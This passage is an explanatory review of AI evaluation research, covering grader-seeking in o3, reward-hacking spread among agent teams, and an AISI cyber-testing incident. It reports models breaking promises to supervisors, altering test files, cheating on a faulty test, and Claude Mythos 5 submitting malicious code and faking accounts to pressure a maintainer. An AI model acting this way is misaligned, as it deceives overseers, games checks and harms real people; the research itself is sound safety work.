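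3. They gave both copies the same tasks, with no mention of either preference, and compared what they did.

Let $R$ be how often a copy's work shows some feature $f$, such as single quotation marks, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G \text{ prefers } f,\ D \text{ opposes } f) - R(G \text{ opposes } f,\ D \text{ prefers } f)$$

The gap is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the other party. The test is counterfactual because it estimates what the same model would have done if it had believed the opposite.

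Writing the preferences into the prompt would have been much simpler, but a model might not believe a strange claim there, or might recognise it as a test, as GPT-5.5 did. The documents never describe how AI models behave, because a model might imitate the description.

An earlier design, which changed a model's beliefs about only one party, did not work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents stating that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Putting two parties in direct conflict rules out this inference.

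The researchers mainly tested OpenAI's o3, using four versions from successive stages of one reinforcement run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The tests covered three harmless choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whichever party opposed it, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The gaps between the other three parties changed comparatively little. This is a valuable control, because those gaps should also have grown if later versions were merely better at absorbing documents.

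A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
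|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds that the late version would break its promise were nearly 70 times as high under one belief as under the other, while for the early version they were about twice as high. The late version had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

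### Checking the measure on models with known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues also tried their method on models for which they knew the right answer, much as mutation testing uses planted faults to check a set of tests. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader.

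The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because its training had worked least well and the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's loyalties from a small gap. Comparing versions of a model is safer, since a bias in the documents should affect both versions.

Two other test models came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to pass by altering the test files. On one choice of style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so these models seem to have learned something broader than that.

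There is good evidence that reinforcement made this line of models more responsive to what they believed a grader wanted. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The test also can't show whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, both of which Højmark and colleagues include in their definition. A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have absorbed the documents without using them during the task.

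### Does cheating spread between agents?

Vaid (2026) studied whether agents learn to cheat from one another in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and Vaid wrote down the design, sample size and predictions of each before running it.

The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was deliberately wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. The faulty test avoids the oracle problem, because a program that passes it has almost certainly broken the rule. Language models then checked the suspicious programs without knowing which condition each agent had been in.

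Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each program labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. These are results from several of the experiments, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| Only the problem, plus a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
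| An empty team record, without that sentence | 6% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid reports that cheating "emerged spontaneously" in teams, citing the 33% of agents that cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. But in the second and third rows of the table, agents working alone cheated often once they had read the sentence about acceptance, and agents in teams rarely cheated without it. This suggests that the instructions produced the first cheats and that being in a team was not necessary.

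The evidence that seeing a cheat leads to more cheating is much stronger, because Vaid controlled what was in the record. But it doesn't show why agents follow the example. An accepted cheat might work as permission, or it might show agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, or both. Changing only the label on the same code changed how many agents cheated, which supports the first explanation. Many agents also cheated after seeing a rejected cheat, which supports the second.

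Vaid found the effect in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but not in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not apply to Anthropic's models in general. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

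Vaid also tested whether the habit carries over to new problems. Some agents had first seen a record with an accepted cheat, and others an empty record. Both groups then got a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record, and 70% of the first group cheated on it, compared with 32% of the second. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit therefore seems to depend mostly on the agent still seeing the earlier conversation. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so this is a much weaker kind of generalisation than a lasting change in the model.

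In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is less conclusive than the ones in the table, because apart from the planted cheater, nobody controlled which agents had cheating neighbours. Copying may also not explain all of the growth, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

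Warnings helped, depending on when they came. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

These experiments show how finished models respond to a shared record, but not whether reinforcement learning made them respond that way, since Vaid did not compare them with versions from before that training. Running Vaid's set-up on the successive versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues used would be a good way to find out.

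### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but no harm resulted.

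During the incident, Mythos 5 had reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. AISI (2026) later investigated how alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as intended or respect its limits, had contributed. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation as a simulation, studied the model's behaviour and asked it about the scope of the task. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

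These answers make it less likely that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought nobody real would suffer. But a model's answer to a direct question may not match the belief it acts on during a task. A tester can check this by rerunning the simulation with one fact changed, such as adding a statement that the maintainer is a real person with no connection to the test. If the model attacks because it thinks its targets are simulated, it should attack less often after this change. An unchanged attack rate would be harder to interpret, because the statement would be false and the model might not believe it. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of prompts partly for this reason.

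Uncertainty about what a model believes also makes good results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising that they were being tested. Either could lower the attack rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

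### Which ideas from software testing carry over?

Regression testing needs little adaptation, since a tester can run the same scenario on every new version of a model. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Testing two versions on the same input is also a form of differential testing. A difference between them is more informative here than one between two unrelated agents, because the versions share most of their history.

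Metamorphic testing works well when a rule should hold whatever else changes. Vaid's instructions forbade cheating in every condition, so the label on a teammate's code should not have affected whether an agent cheated.

Fuzzing is harder to transfer to language models. A program can generate millions of prompts, but no check as simple as "the robot fell over" detects deception or reward-seeking. When another model judges the results, as GPT-4o did for changes of strategy, the tester has to test that model too. Measuring coverage is at least as difficult, because nobody can list all the situations that could arise in a conversation.

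The software-testing assumption that transfers least well to language models trained by reinforcement is that software behaves the same in a test as in use. Engineers normally fix a bug, run the failed test again and take a pass as evidence that the repair worked. Højmark and colleagues point out that training a reward-seeking model on the cases it failed may only teach it what the grader rewards in those cases. It would then pass the old test but could still misbehave when it predicts that its output won't be graded. To check the repair, a tester needs situations that were not used in the training and that the model is unlikely to recognise as tests.
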